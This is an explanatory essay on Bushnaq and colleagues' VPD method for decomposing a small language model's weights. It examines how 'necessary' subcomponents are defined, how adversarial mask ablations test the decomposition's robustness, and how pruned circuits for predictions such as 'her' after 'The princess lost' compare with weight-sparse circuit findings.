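VPD can find parts that the network uses constantly, even though they incur a high penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues mention two subcomponents, one in a query matrix and one in a key matrix, that capture a general tendency to attend to the previous token and are important on nearly every token. A commenter on their announcement worried that the most important circuits might be in constant use. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that circuits used on every token would be hard to tell apart, but that separating circuits used a little less often should in theory lower the training loss, unless the circuits are always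 used together.

This seems right for circuits that need two subcomponents anyway. If the network uses each circuit independently on 90% of tokens, two mixed subcomponents would each be important on 99%, and separating them brings both down to 90%. It is wrong for circuits that fit into one rank-one matrix, because one subcomponent important on 99% of tokens incurs a much smaller penalty than two important on 90% each. With VPD's batch size and coefficients, separating two such circuits reduces the penalty only if the network uses each of them on less than about 12% of tokens (assuming equal, independent use and importances of 0 or 1).

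### What happens when importances become yes or no

Deciding which subcomponents are necessary requires a threshold on causal importance. Bushnaq and colleagues use several in the VPD paper. They count every subcomponent with an importance above 0 to get the average of 205 per position, but use a threshold of 0.01 to group subcomponents into components and 0.1 to choose the example texts from which a language model writes labels. An importance of 0.05 is therefore high enough for a subcomponent to be counted in the average, but too low for choosing an example text.

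They also measured how well the language model predicts unseen text under different masking rules, always without the Delta-components:

| Masking rule | Within the range the importances permit? | Validation loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 2.71 | 100% |
| All masks 1 | yes | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks between the importance and 1 | yes | 2.84 | 26.9% |
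| 1 if the importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | yes | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| 1 if above 0.1, otherwise 0 | no | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Mask equal to the importance | yes | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| 1 if above 0.5, otherwise 0 | no | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss. A model's loss falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so these percentages exaggerate small differences near the top of the table. The first 0.01 of extra loss lowers the percentage by almost 18 points, while the 0.08 between 2.94 and 3.02 lowers it by less than 4. When the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, the probability that the model gives the correct next token falls by about a fifth on (geometric) average.

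The only other published figure of this kind that Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10%, for a method that replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse reconstruction. VPD's figures cover all the decomposed matrices at once, which is a harder test. But the comparison assumes that both models were trained with similar compute efficiency, which may not be true.

If the importances met the strict definition, every rule marked "yes" would give a loss close to 2.71. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 gives 2.94, so the ones marked as completely unimportant do contribute something together. Removing them raises the loss by 0.22 compared with leaving every mask at 1. At an average position, roughly 9,767 subcomponents are in use but unimportant, so the increase is about 0.00002 for each, far below the lowest penalty in the table above. (This is only a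 rough guide, because losses don't really divide up this way.) Giving them all an importance of 1 would add at least 2.9 to the penalty. Leaving them out is therefore correct by the standard used in training, even though their individually negligible effects add up to a noticeable increase in loss.

Fractional importances matter too. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 increases the loss by only 0.01, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 adds another 0.07. This is expected, since an importance of 0.3 permits removing only 70% of a subcomponent. The definition also permits scaling every subcomponent down to its importance, but doing so gives a higher loss than rounding the positive importances up to 1. The model therefore uses some of what the importances mark as removable, at least when all of it is removed at once.

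The method in *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) avoids fractions by keeping or removing each rank-one piece entirely. Instead of using a penalty, it fixes the average number of pieces used per token. The paper decomposes one matrix in each of three models and sets this average to 32. Using on-or-off pieces and a fixed average removes the effect of $p$ and the ambiguity between slack and small contributions. But someone still has to choose the number in advance, as with APD's $k$, although individual tokens can use more or fewer pieces. The method trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the model's final output, and it omits VPD's ablation losses, which had mixed or negative effects in the paper's tests. The on-or-off result therefore shows which pieces the reconstruction uses, but removing the others could still change the model's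 prediction.

### A sliding cut-off

Bushnaq and colleagues instead propose replacing the importance with a predicted cut-off scale for each subcomponent, the point at which it should drop out of the description as one puts more weight on brevity and less on accuracy. They describe their current importances as largely binary, whereas subcomponents affect the output to varying degrees. With cut-off scales, one decomposition could give a short, rough account of a prediction or a long, precise one. Today's fractional importances allow this to some extent, as the different thresholds in the table show, but VPD doesn't train them for it.

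One way to make the proposal exact is to choose the set of parts that minimises the error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each part included. A part's cut-off is the value of $\lambda$ at which it leaves the set. In the first example, removing the part that supplies 10 and removing the part that supplies 2.5 both cause a squared error of 4, so both get a cut-off of 4, which removes the misleading difference between 0.2 and 0.8. The tolerance also becomes explicit, because readers can choose $\lambda$ themselves, whereas VPD's coefficients currently set it for them.

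Redundancy still forces an arbitrary choice. In the OR, losing both parts causes an error of 1, so at any penalty below 1 the best set contains one of them. That part gets a cut-off of 1 and the other gets 0, but either part could be the one chosen.

A single cut-off also works only if parts leave the description, and never enter it, as the penalty for each part kept rises. Suppose a network has two outputs that each need a total of 1 and ignore any excess. Part A supplies 1 to the first output, part B supplies 1 to the second, and part C supplies 0.9 to both. Keeping A and B gives no error. Keeping only C gives a squared error of 0.02 with one part fewer. The best description is therefore {A, B} when the penalty is below 0.02, {C} when it is between 0.02 and 1.98, and empty above 1.98. Because C enters the description as the penalty rises past 0.02, no single cut-off for C gives the right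 answer on both sides of that value.

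## How hard should one try to break the model?

Random ablation measures how well a decomposition reproduces the network's output on average, but the any-combination test requires it to do so for every permitted set of masks. The difference matters when only rare combinations of masks damage the output. Suppose an output breaks only if 20 particular masks all fall below 0.1, and the importance function gives all 20 subcomponents an importance of 0. A uniform draw puts one mask below 0.1 with probability 0.1, and all 20 with probability $10^{-20}$. VPD's training run covers about $1.3\times10^{10}$ text positions (400,000 steps of 32,768 positions), so the expected number of such failures in training is about $10^{-10}$. The reconstruction loss would stay at zero and the minimality penalty would keep all 20 importances at 0, although the network needs at least one of these subcomponents.

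The average of many independent draws also stays close to its expected value. If 9,767 subcomponents have an importance of 0, their random masks average 0.5, give or take 0.003. Random ablation therefore removes about half of the unimportant material nearly every time, and almost never tests what happens when most of it is gone.

VPD adds adversarial ablation to deal with this. Training adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the damage from the worst masks an optimizer can find.

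### Following the slope

As in SPD, the mask of a subcomponent with importance $g$ is $m=g+(1-g)\,r$. Bushnaq and colleagues call $r$ the source. Random ablation draws it at random, while adversarial ablation chooses it to maximise the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\max_{r}\;\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}D\Big(f(x_b\mid W),\;f\big(x_b\mid W'_b(r)\big)\Big),$$

where $B$ is the number of texts in a batch, every source lies between 0 and 1, and $D$ is the KL divergence. The search method is projected gradient ascent:

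1. Run the model with the current masks and measure how far its output is from the original.
2. Compute how fast this error would change if each source changed slightly.
3. Move every source a small step in the direction that increases the error.
4. Clamp the sources, setting any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
5. Repeat.

Clamping keeps each subcomponent's mask between its importance and 1, which limits how much of each subcomponent the attack can remove. The attack also controls the masks of the Delta-components.

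A made-up case shows how much faster this is than drawing at random. Suppose 20 subcomponents each add half a point to a 10-point lead of one option over another, and all 20 have an importance of 0. Random masks remove about half of the lead, and the average KL divergence is only about 0.008. An attack that starts with every source at 0.5 and lowers each by 0.1 per step gives:

| Steps | Remaining lead | KL divergence |
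|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.693 |

After five steps, the error is more than 80 times the random average. If we assume that the importances are 0 or 1 and that the 20 subcomponents matter nowhere else, then with VPD's loss coefficients and random ablation alone, the total loss is lowest when 5 of the 20 count as necessary. Adding the worst-case masks raises this number to about 14.

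The attack works only when the error has a slope to follow. If the error in the opening example is exactly zero until all 20 masks are below 0.1, every slope is zero at a typical starting point, and the attack leaves the sources unchanged. So the attack can fail even when a harmful combination exists.

### Which inputs share the same masks

Bushnaq and colleagues would ideally use one set of sources for the whole dataset, for reasons related to noise (discussed below). This would take too much computation during training, so they use different schemes for training and evaluation.

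| | Training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | sources carry over from the previous batch | fresh sources for each batch |
| Updates per batch | 3 | 20 to 320 in the published test |
| Sources for each subcomponent | one for each text slot and position in the batch | the same source across the batch |

In training, a subcomponent has a separate source for each slot in the batch, such as the 40th token of the third text. With 64 texts of 512 tokens, this makes about 1.3 billion sources. Each source stays in its slot from one batch to the next, so it is shared by texts in successive batches but not by texts in the same batch. The optimizer typically moves a source by about 0.01 per update. A source therefore changes by roughly 0.03 while any one text is in its slot, which is too little to tune the masks to that text, and it needs more than 30 batches to get from 0 to 1.

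For evaluation, the notation drops the text and position indices, which implies that the entire batch shares one source per subcomponent. But the written description refers only to sharing across the batch, which could also mean that each of the 512 positions has its own source. In either case, the masks can still differ between texts because the importances differ.

The fresh sources are included in case training pushes the persistent sources into a local maximum, where no small change increases the error but much worse masks exist elsewhere. The adversarial loss would then be low even though the decomposition isn't robust.

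At the end of training, the KL divergence was 0.24 under random masks and 0.57 under the persistent sources. In evaluation, fresh sources raised it to 0.93. Part of the gap between 0.57 and 0.93 may be because the training attack, like the random ablations, masks only a random selection of the weight matrices at each step.

VPD keeps the random loss alongside the adversarial one. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the random loss stops training from stalling early. It also prevents training from prioritizing worst-case masks over ordinary ones.

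### The test model and a run without the attack

VPD's 67-million-parameter language model is a four-layer transformer with six attention heads and a 3,072-neuron MLP in each layer. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. About 28 million of its parameters are outside the tables that convert tokens into vectors. The 24 decomposed matrices are the query, key, value and output matrices of each attention block and the two matrices of each MLP.

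| Layer | Subcomponents available | In use | Necessary at an average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

A subcomponent is "in use" if its average importance is above one in a million, and "necessary" at a position if its importance there is above 0. About 2% of the subcomponents in use are necessary at a typical position, and almost half of those are in the last layer.

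Bushnaq and colleagues tested what the adversarial loss contributes by repeating the training without it and changing nothing else. The adversarial loss affected prediction error most at small source values, where masks are close to the importances and most of the unimportant material is missing. This is what one would expect if random draws rarely produce such masks.

The control supports training against an attack, but it compares only one run of each kind, and low error at small source values doesn't imply robustness to masks that an optimizer picks individually. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that, without adversarial training, an attack can find masks that do more damage than random ones. This is also true of VPD, where the attack raises the KL divergence from 0.24 to 0.93, so it doesn't by itself distinguish the two runs.

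### What happens after 20 steps

They then attacked the finished decomposition for longer, using a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each.

| Attack steps | KL divergence from the original | Relative probability of a likely token |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 0.26 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 0.02 |
| 160 | 25.3 | $10^{-11}$ |
| 320 | 40.2 | $3\times10^{-18}$ |

The last column is $e^{-\text{KL}}$, the factor by which the attack multiplies the probability of a token drawn from the original model's prediction, on (geometric) average. After 20 steps, this factor is a bit less than one half. Bushnaq and colleagues were surprised that text generated under a 20-step attack still made some sense.

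After 160 steps, the attacked model's KL divergence is 25.3. This is much worse than a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, whose KL divergence would be at most $\ln 50{,}277\approx10.8$. A value this high means that the attacked model gives almost all its probability to tokens that had low probability under the original.

The importances permit every mask in this test, so under the strict definition all five KL divergences should be close to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160 or more, and list this among its limitations.

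More steps don't necessarily move the sources further, because Bushnaq and colleagues use smaller steps in longer attacks. Their rule of thumb is to keep the number of steps times the step size at about 2. If the table follows this rule, the later rows measure how precisely the attack can tune the masks. The divergence is still rising between 160 and 320 steps, so the true worst case could be higher than 40.2.

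An attack can only give a lower bound on the worst case, while formal verification can give an upper bound. Hadad and colleagues varied the removed parts of a network and also used verification to test their image-classifier circuits on changed inputs. They joined each network to a copy of its circuit so both received the same input. Verification software then checked whether any input in a small region around the chosen images could make the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance.

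When Hadad and colleagues selected circuits by comparing outputs on sampled images alone, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits, depending on the dataset, stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. The circuits found with the verifier all passed but took far longer to find, as in their tests on removed parts. They acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models. For language models, researchers must currently rely on attacks, which can find failures but can't rule them out.

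### Noise from unused circuits

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring a decomposition to withstand attacks of any length would be too strict, because a network can contain more circuits than neurons, with only a few in use on any input. The unused circuits share neurons with those in use and add a little interference to the output.

Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each shift an output by 0.001, up or down at random. The shifts mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about $0.001\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.1$. Random masks change this total by only about 0.06. But an attacker can remove every circuit that shifts the output down and keep the 5,000 or so that shift it up, for a total of about $5{,}000\times0.001=5$. This is 50 times the original total. With $N$ circuits the ratio is $\sqrt N/2$, so the problem gets worse as networks grow.

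If the importances had to prevent this, nearly every circuit would count as necessary. With $n$ removable circuits, an attacker can shift the output by about $0.001\times n/2$. That shift stays below 0.1 only if no more than about 200 circuits are removable, so the other 9,800 would count as necessary even though they influence the output only through noise.

*Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) works out where such noise would come from. It describes how to fit $T$ circuits, each $d$ neurons wide, into layers of $D$ neurons, where $D < Td$ and only $z$ circuits are active at a time. Signals from the active circuits leak into inactive ones that share neurons with them, and return to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. An inactive circuit's weights are still present even though its activations may be zero, so the noise depends on the total number of circuits.

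The contributions are uncorrelated in this construction, and so the typical error grows with the square root of $T$. Ignoring constants and the slow build-up over layers, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}}.$$

The post also estimates the largest error on any circuit for any input. It is greater by a factor of $\sqrt{z\log T}$, or about 10 for $T = 10{,}000$ circuits with $z = 10$ active. A network can therefore tolerate its worst input and still fail under the worst ablation, because an attacker who chooses which circuits to remove can undo the cancellation.

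This construction was designed by hand, and we don't yet know how far trained language models work this way. It limits interference by allowing two circuits to share at most one large-network neuron for each neuron of a small circuit. *Rotations in Superposition* uses the same construction and also relies on a limit of this kind for its error calculations. Real interference may also be less random, since *Circuits in Superposition 2* notes that the errors of circuits doing similar things can add up systematically.

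### Does sharing masks solve the problem?

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish systematic defects, where one choice of masks changes the output on many inputs, from noise that an attacker can exploit only by tuning the masks to one input. Their example is an edit that erases some of a model's knowledge of biology by removing subcomponents that are important only in biology texts. This edit is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated input, and even if it did, the damage would be limited to that input. If the decomposition were systematically defective, the same edit could change the output on many unrelated texts. This is the reason for sharing masks across inputs.

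One can estimate how much protection sharing gives in the example with 10,000 circuits. If each circuit's shift has a random sign that is independent from one input to the next, and $P$ inputs share the same masks, a standard result about random matrices limits the typical shift that any choice of masks can cause to about

$$0.001\,\sqrt N\left(1+\sqrt{\frac NP}\right).$$

When all 65,536 positions in the evaluation batch share masks, the limit is about 0.14, barely above the ordinary noise of 0.1. It rises to about 1 when masks are shared across the 128 texts but differ by position. An attack on a single input can reach 5. The limit therefore depends heavily on whether positions share evaluation sources.

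The estimate also suggests that this simple kind of noise doesn't explain the collapse at 160 steps, since that attack already used shared masks. The estimate isn't conclusive, because a real network is nonlinear and has correlated noise, and small errors can grow from layer to layer. Still, a set of masks that ruins predictions across a whole batch looks more like a systematic defect than noise. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much better robustness is achievable.

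Sharing masks can hide rare failures, though, because the attack maximises the average error and so tends to find masks that do some harm everywhere rather than masks that ruin a few predictions. A KL divergence of 10 at one position in a thousand raises the average by only 0.01. A decomposition could therefore score well while being badly wrong about a rare behaviour, which may be the one a researcher wants to understand.

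Sharing is also impossible when the aim is to explain a single prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues then let the attack control only the subcomponents whose original importance on the prompt was above 0, and they draw the masks of the others at random. This prevents the attack from controlling most of the noise, but it assumes that every subcomponent that matters had an original importance above 0.

### Robust enough for what?

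Bushnaq and colleagues leave open how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which ablations someone would realistically perform to understand or edit the model, and on which inputs. If none of those ablations is likely to break the model, it may not matter that others would. In a footnote, they accept that even unused circuits are somewhat involved in producing the output, so a description that omits them is only "mostly" mechanistically faithful. They think the much shorter description is usually worth the loss of faithfulness.

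The noise example supports their point that exceptions can be very rare. If each of the 10,000 circuits is either kept or removed, fewer than one combination in $10^{78}$ shifts the output by more than 1. But rarity alone can't settle the question, because the failure at the start of this section was also extremely rare under random draws. Suppose those 20 subcomponents all deal with chemistry. Someone who wanted to erase the model's knowledge of chemistry would remove all 20 at once and run into the failure on the first attempt. This is a good argument for judging robustness by practical use, since it matters whether anyone has a reason to choose the combination, not how rare it is among random draws.

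The practical standard is less reassuring when an optimizer chooses the edit. Bushnaq and colleagues, for instance, propose to train edits built from the vectors of particular subcomponents. This training follows gradients, as the attack does, so it could exploit noise or defects that a person choosing subcomponents by topic would never find.

A more basic objection is that necessity now depends on the user's purposes and the attacker's budget. The dependence on purposes seems acceptable if researchers state it openly, since choosing which ablations are relevant is much like choosing the tolerance, which the definition already required.

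Dependence on the budget is harder to defend, because the purpose of studying the network doesn't determine the number of attack steps, their size or the starting values. Bushnaq and colleagues call their current search relatively primitive and hope for a better one. If they train with it, some subcomponents that now count as unnecessary may become necessary, as in the example where the number of necessary subcomponents rose from 5 to 14, even though the network and the reasons for studying it would be the same.

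Researchers can avoid this problem by specifying which ablations must preserve the output, instead of how hard to search for harmful ones. For example, combining explanations of different inputs requires the model to preserve its output on one input when it keeps only the subcomponents necessary for that input plus those necessary for other inputs. The evaluation batch has about 2.1 billion pairs of positions, and researchers could test a random sample of them without any attack. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, directing the attack towards sums of subcomponents that are important on other inputs in the batch. An optimizer would still be useful for finding the worst cases within the specified set of ablations. Its budget would affect how confident we can be that a subcomponent is unnecessary, but not what "unnecessary" means.

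## One prediction, three sets of "necessary" subcomponents

VPD's small language model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to know which subcomponents produce this word. The trained importances don't isolate those subcomponents, because they cover every prediction the model makes on the prompt. At the average of 205 necessary subcomponents per position, the three-word prompt would have about 600.

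### Pruning for one word

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore kept the model and its subcomponents fixed and fitted new importances to this one prediction. No auxiliary network predicts these importances. Each subcomponent has its own adjustable number at each position, which starts at the trained value, and only subcomponents with a trained importance above 0 can take part. An optimizer then minimises

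$$-\log p_{\text{masked}}(\text{her})+\lambda\sum |g|^{p},$$

where $p_{\text{masked}}(\text{her})$ is the probability of "her" after "lost" in the masked model, $\lambda$ sets the price of importance, and $p=0.3$.

They did this with three kinds of masks. The simplest sets each subcomponent's mask equal to its importance, so a subcomponent with an importance of 0 is always absent. The second draws the masks at random from the permitted range, and the third combines random masks with masks from a four-step attack.

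| Masks used for pruning | Subcomponents kept | "her", masks equal to importances | "her", random masks | "her", under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the importances | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | not reported | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Testing the set of six only with random masks would have revealed no problem. The attack practically eliminates the prediction, even though it is allowed to change only what the importances mark as removable.

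Part of the difference between 6 and 150 could come from the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, which was 1.0 for the small set and 0.09 for the large one. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which extracts circuits from vision models, the circuits of the unpruned models shrink from 20.6% to 7.5% of the nodes as the sparsity coefficient grows fourfold. But a second prompt, discussed below, allows a comparison at the same penalty. With $\lambda=0.1$, pruning without random or adversarial masks kept 14 subcomponents for one prediction, and pruning with both kept 162 for a very similar one. The choice of masks therefore seems to explain most of the difference.

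### What the six subcomponents do

The six form two pathways. One starts at "princess", where two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to female names and words about women (one of them also responds in unrelated contexts, perhaps scientific ones). A value subcomponent and an output subcomponent in the last attention layer then carry this information to "lost", where it raises the score of "her". The other pathway starts at "lost", where two subcomponents in the third layer's MLP respond to the verb and raise the scores of pronouns that could follow it.

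There is some evidence that these pathways are real. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the last-layer output subcomponent from the original model, the top prediction changed to "his". The two pathways also make the largest positive contributions to "her" in the set of 150, according to gradient attributions. When used alone, the six subcomponents still predict "her" on "The lady lost" with a probability of 0.895, although random masks lower it to 0.275.

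However, the set of six contains no query or key subcomponents, so each head spreads its attention evenly over "The", "princess" and "lost" (assuming the layer has no bias terms). In the original model, the last layer attends to "princess" because it tends to attend to the previous word. The six subcomponents therefore predict the right word using a different attention pattern from the original model's.

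Bushnaq and colleagues don't explain the full set of 150. They suggest that the six can make "her" likely but fail to suppress other pathways that would predict something else. This resembles the earlier example of a disruptive part and its blockers. Suppose the lead of "her" over its rivals, in log-odds, is

$$3h-6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-b),$$

where $h$ is the mask of a part that supports "her", $c$ that of a part that supports a rival, and $b$ that of a part that blocks the rival. The intact model has a lead of 3, or a probability of 0.95. Keeping only $h$ gives the same lead. If $h$ stays intact and the other two masks are random, the lead is still 2 on average. But an attack that keeps $c$ and removes $b$ turns the lead into −3, which lowers the probability to 0.05. A set that withstands this attack has to include $b$ as well as $h$.

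If the explanation is right, many of the 150 subcomponents play the same role as $b$, and the rival pathways they block need not be in the set. This explanation is a plausible guess, but nobody has checked it by working out what the other 144 subcomponents do.

### A prince and a bracket

Given "The prince lost", the model predicts "his" with a probability of 0.512. Pruning with random and adversarial masks kept 160 subcomponents, which gave "his" a probability of 1.000 when used alone, 0.998 under random masks and 0.383 under adversarial masks. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess set, 95 also appear in this set at the same positions. Pruning with masks equal to the importances again kept six subcomponents, which again failed under adversarial masks.

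The four subcomponents that carry information from "prince" are less specific to gender than their counterparts for "princess", though they respond more often in male contexts. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his", so this small set would give the same answer for a prince and a princess. They take this as a sign that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them.

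The two small sets contain different subcomponents for the verb. The set for "princess" includes two third-layer subcomponents but omits the first-layer ones that feed them. The set for "prince" includes two of those first-layer subcomponents but omits the third-layer pair. Both larger sets contain the whole chain. Either half is apparently enough when nothing competes with it, much as either part is enough in the OR, so a reader relying on the small sets would describe what looks like the same mechanism in two different ways.

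The other case study is the prompt "< u , v >", where the model correctly predicts the closing bracket after "v" with a probability of 0.547. Pruning kept 158 subcomponents with random and adversarial masks, and 14 with masks equal to the importances. The comparison at equal penalty above used this set of 14 and the set of 162 for the closing bracket after "u", which the model predicts less confidently.

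Bushnaq and colleagues also removed some of these subcomponents from the original model:

| Removed from the original model | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| One subcomponent in the last layer's MLP | 0.158 |
| One subcomponent in the third layer's MLP | 0.243 |
| Both of these | 0.046 |
| The second-layer attention outputs at "v" | 0.015 |
| The third-layer attention outputs at "v" | 0.020 |

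The two MLP subcomponents are in both the small and the large set. Removing one lowers the log-odds by 1.86, removing the other lowers the log-odds by 1.32, and removing both lowers the log-odds by 3.22, almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. So neither acts as a backup for the other here.

Removing the second-layer attention outputs ruins the prediction in the original model and in the set of 158 under attack, where the probability falls to 0.021. But when each subcomponent's mask equals its importance, removing the same outputs from that set leaves the probability at about 1.000. A researcher relying on those masks would wrongly conclude that the second attention layer doesn't matter for this prediction.

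The set of 14 has a similar gap. The pathways that Bushnaq and colleagues describe in it run from the opening bracket to the third layer's attention, directly or through the first layer's MLP, and skip the second layer's attention. If the set contains none of the second-layer outputs, then removing those outputs is one of the combinations it has to withstand, and no optimizer is needed to make it fail.

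Activation-based methods can take such shortcuts too. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a method that describes a model through a sparse substitute whose units can write to several later layers. In a toy model that computes a known logical function, the substitute can turn a multi-step circuit into a sum of one-step circuits, which produces the correct outputs but leaves out the intermediate steps.

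### Is the small set wrong?

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the small sets are mechanistically unfaithful, because the attack finds a permitted combination of removals that destroys the prediction.

One can object that the search for the six never required this. The search covered only the case in which everything else is absent, so the question was only which subcomponents are enough to produce "her". Bushnaq and colleagues agree that the six are sufficient, and failing a test that the search didn't include doesn't make that answer wrong.

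This is fair if researchers present the set as one way to obtain the output. But they usually present a circuit as what the model uses, and the small sets are poor descriptions of that. The missing query and key subcomponents and the neglected attention layer are both evidence of this, and neither depends on an attack.

Bushnaq and colleagues also object that the small sets often do better at the task than the model itself. A set that explains how the model gets 0.586 should not give 0.895. But the set of 150 gives 1.000, so it is worse by this standard.

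The loss function explains both results. The loss keeps falling as the probability of "her" rises past the original 0.586, so it doesn't penalise removing support for rival words. If we group all the other tokens together, raising the probability from 0.586 to 0.999 gives a KL divergence of about 2.2, while the attack's change to 0.443 gives only about 0.04. These figures are lower bounds on the divergence over the full vocabulary. The set of 150 therefore changes the output even under random masks. Its subcomponents are necessary for keeping "her" likely, which isn't the property VPD's training is meant to identify. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a version of the loss that uses KL divergence and would penalise overshooting, but these case studies don't use it.

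The evidence that 150 is the right number is much weaker than the evidence that six is too few. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the drop to 0.443 under a short attack means the set still misses some of the relevant computation. A longer attack might do far more damage, since the whole decomposition held up reasonably well against 20 steps but collapsed at 160. The set may also include superfluous subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that all 150 probably play some role because the optimizer would otherwise have pruned them, but optimizers don't always find everything they could remove.

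### Circuits reported as necessary and sufficient

Bushnaq and colleagues believe the problem affects a large part of circuit-finding research, since most of it searches for masks without an attack. That is a broad claim to base on a few prompts in one small model. They also pruned for one answer to one prompt at a time, which makes it easy for a spurious circuit to succeed. The six subcomponents that predict "his" for both the prince and the princess would fail on any task that included both prompts.

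Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a more demanding design in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which should make circuits easier to isolate. The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Each task includes prompts for both answers, so a circuit can't succeed by always giving the same one.

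For each task, Gao and colleagues learned a mask that assigns 0 or 1 to every node (a small unit such as a neuron or an attention channel). The same mask applies to all prompts and positions. They fix each deleted node at its average activation over the training data instead of setting it to zero. The optimizer minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. This yields the smallest circuit they can find with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. Finally, they rescale and shift the circuit's output scores, which are often badly calibrated after pruning.

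The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues describe their circuits as necessary and sufficient because deleting everything outside a circuit preserves performance on the task, while deleting the circuit from the full model severely damages that performance.

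The first experiment is a joint-removal test. The second shows that the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit, but not that every node in the circuit is needed or that the model uses nothing else. In the example with $h$, $b$ and $c$, the set containing only $h$ passes both experiments even though it omits the blocker. Keeping only $h$ leaves the lead at 3, and deleting $h$ from the full model reduces the lead to 0. The six subcomponents for "her" would probably pass too, since deleting just one of them from the model changes the top prediction to "his".

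The two experiments can also give conflicting results, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows with 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. It measures the target word's probability when only the circuit remains, and the fraction of that probability left when the circuit is deleted. With 20 neurons per circuit, the first score averages 1.01 times the full model's probability, and the median of the second is 0.12. For some prompts, however, a small circuit reproduces the prediction, but deleting it leaves much of the probability intact, which suggests redundant pathways. The paper also notes that circuits can score above the full model when the neurons outside them suppress the target word on balance. This fits what Bushnaq and colleagues suspect about the princess prompt.

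Some methods test each part of a circuit, but only by removing it from the circuit rather than from the full model. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches for circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks in two Qwen3 language models and verifies that removing any one part makes the final circuit fail. But when either A or B is enough to produce the prediction, the circuit {A} passes this test even though the full model works without A.

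Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, an earlier proposal under which an irrelevant node must be replaceable by any value it takes on the training data. In early experiments, this standard was much harder to meet than one that replaces the node with its average value. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicates their main results and presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't match the model's "true computations".

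One example from Gao and colleagues shows how a good description can leave out something the model uses. Their circuit for counting nested brackets stores the nesting depth in one channel, and two successive attention layers write to that channel. Gao and colleagues deleted the later layer's contribution by hand and scaled up the earlier one to compensate. Across general Python code, setting the later contribution to zero raises the loss by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a multiple of the earlier one raises the loss by only 0.0007. The later contribution is therefore mostly redundant, and omitting it makes the circuit simpler, but the intact model relies on it. The researchers warn that such rescaling can hide superposition if it is used generally.

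The best evidence for the bracket circuit comes from predicting the model's mistakes, not from ablation. According to the circuit analysis, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, which suggests two ways to make it fail. A very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close too many. Both predictions were correct, and the failure on long lists occurred in the unpruned model and in ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit that just happened to produce the right outputs would be unlikely to predict such failures. The results therefore support the part of the mechanism that the circuit describes, though other parts of the model may still contribute.

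## Necessary relative to what: the replacement, the output, the data and the pieces

Gao and colleagues fixed each deleted node at its average activation, while SPD and VPD multiply a removed subcomponent by zero. A part can count as necessary under one rule and unnecessary under the other. Whether it counts as necessary also depends on which output has to stay the same, which texts researchers use to train the decomposition, and how the decomposition divides the weights.

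### What to put in place of a removed part

When researchers remove an activation, they must replace it with another number for later layers to use. The usual choices are zero, the part's mean activation, or its activation on another input (resampling). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model's activations.

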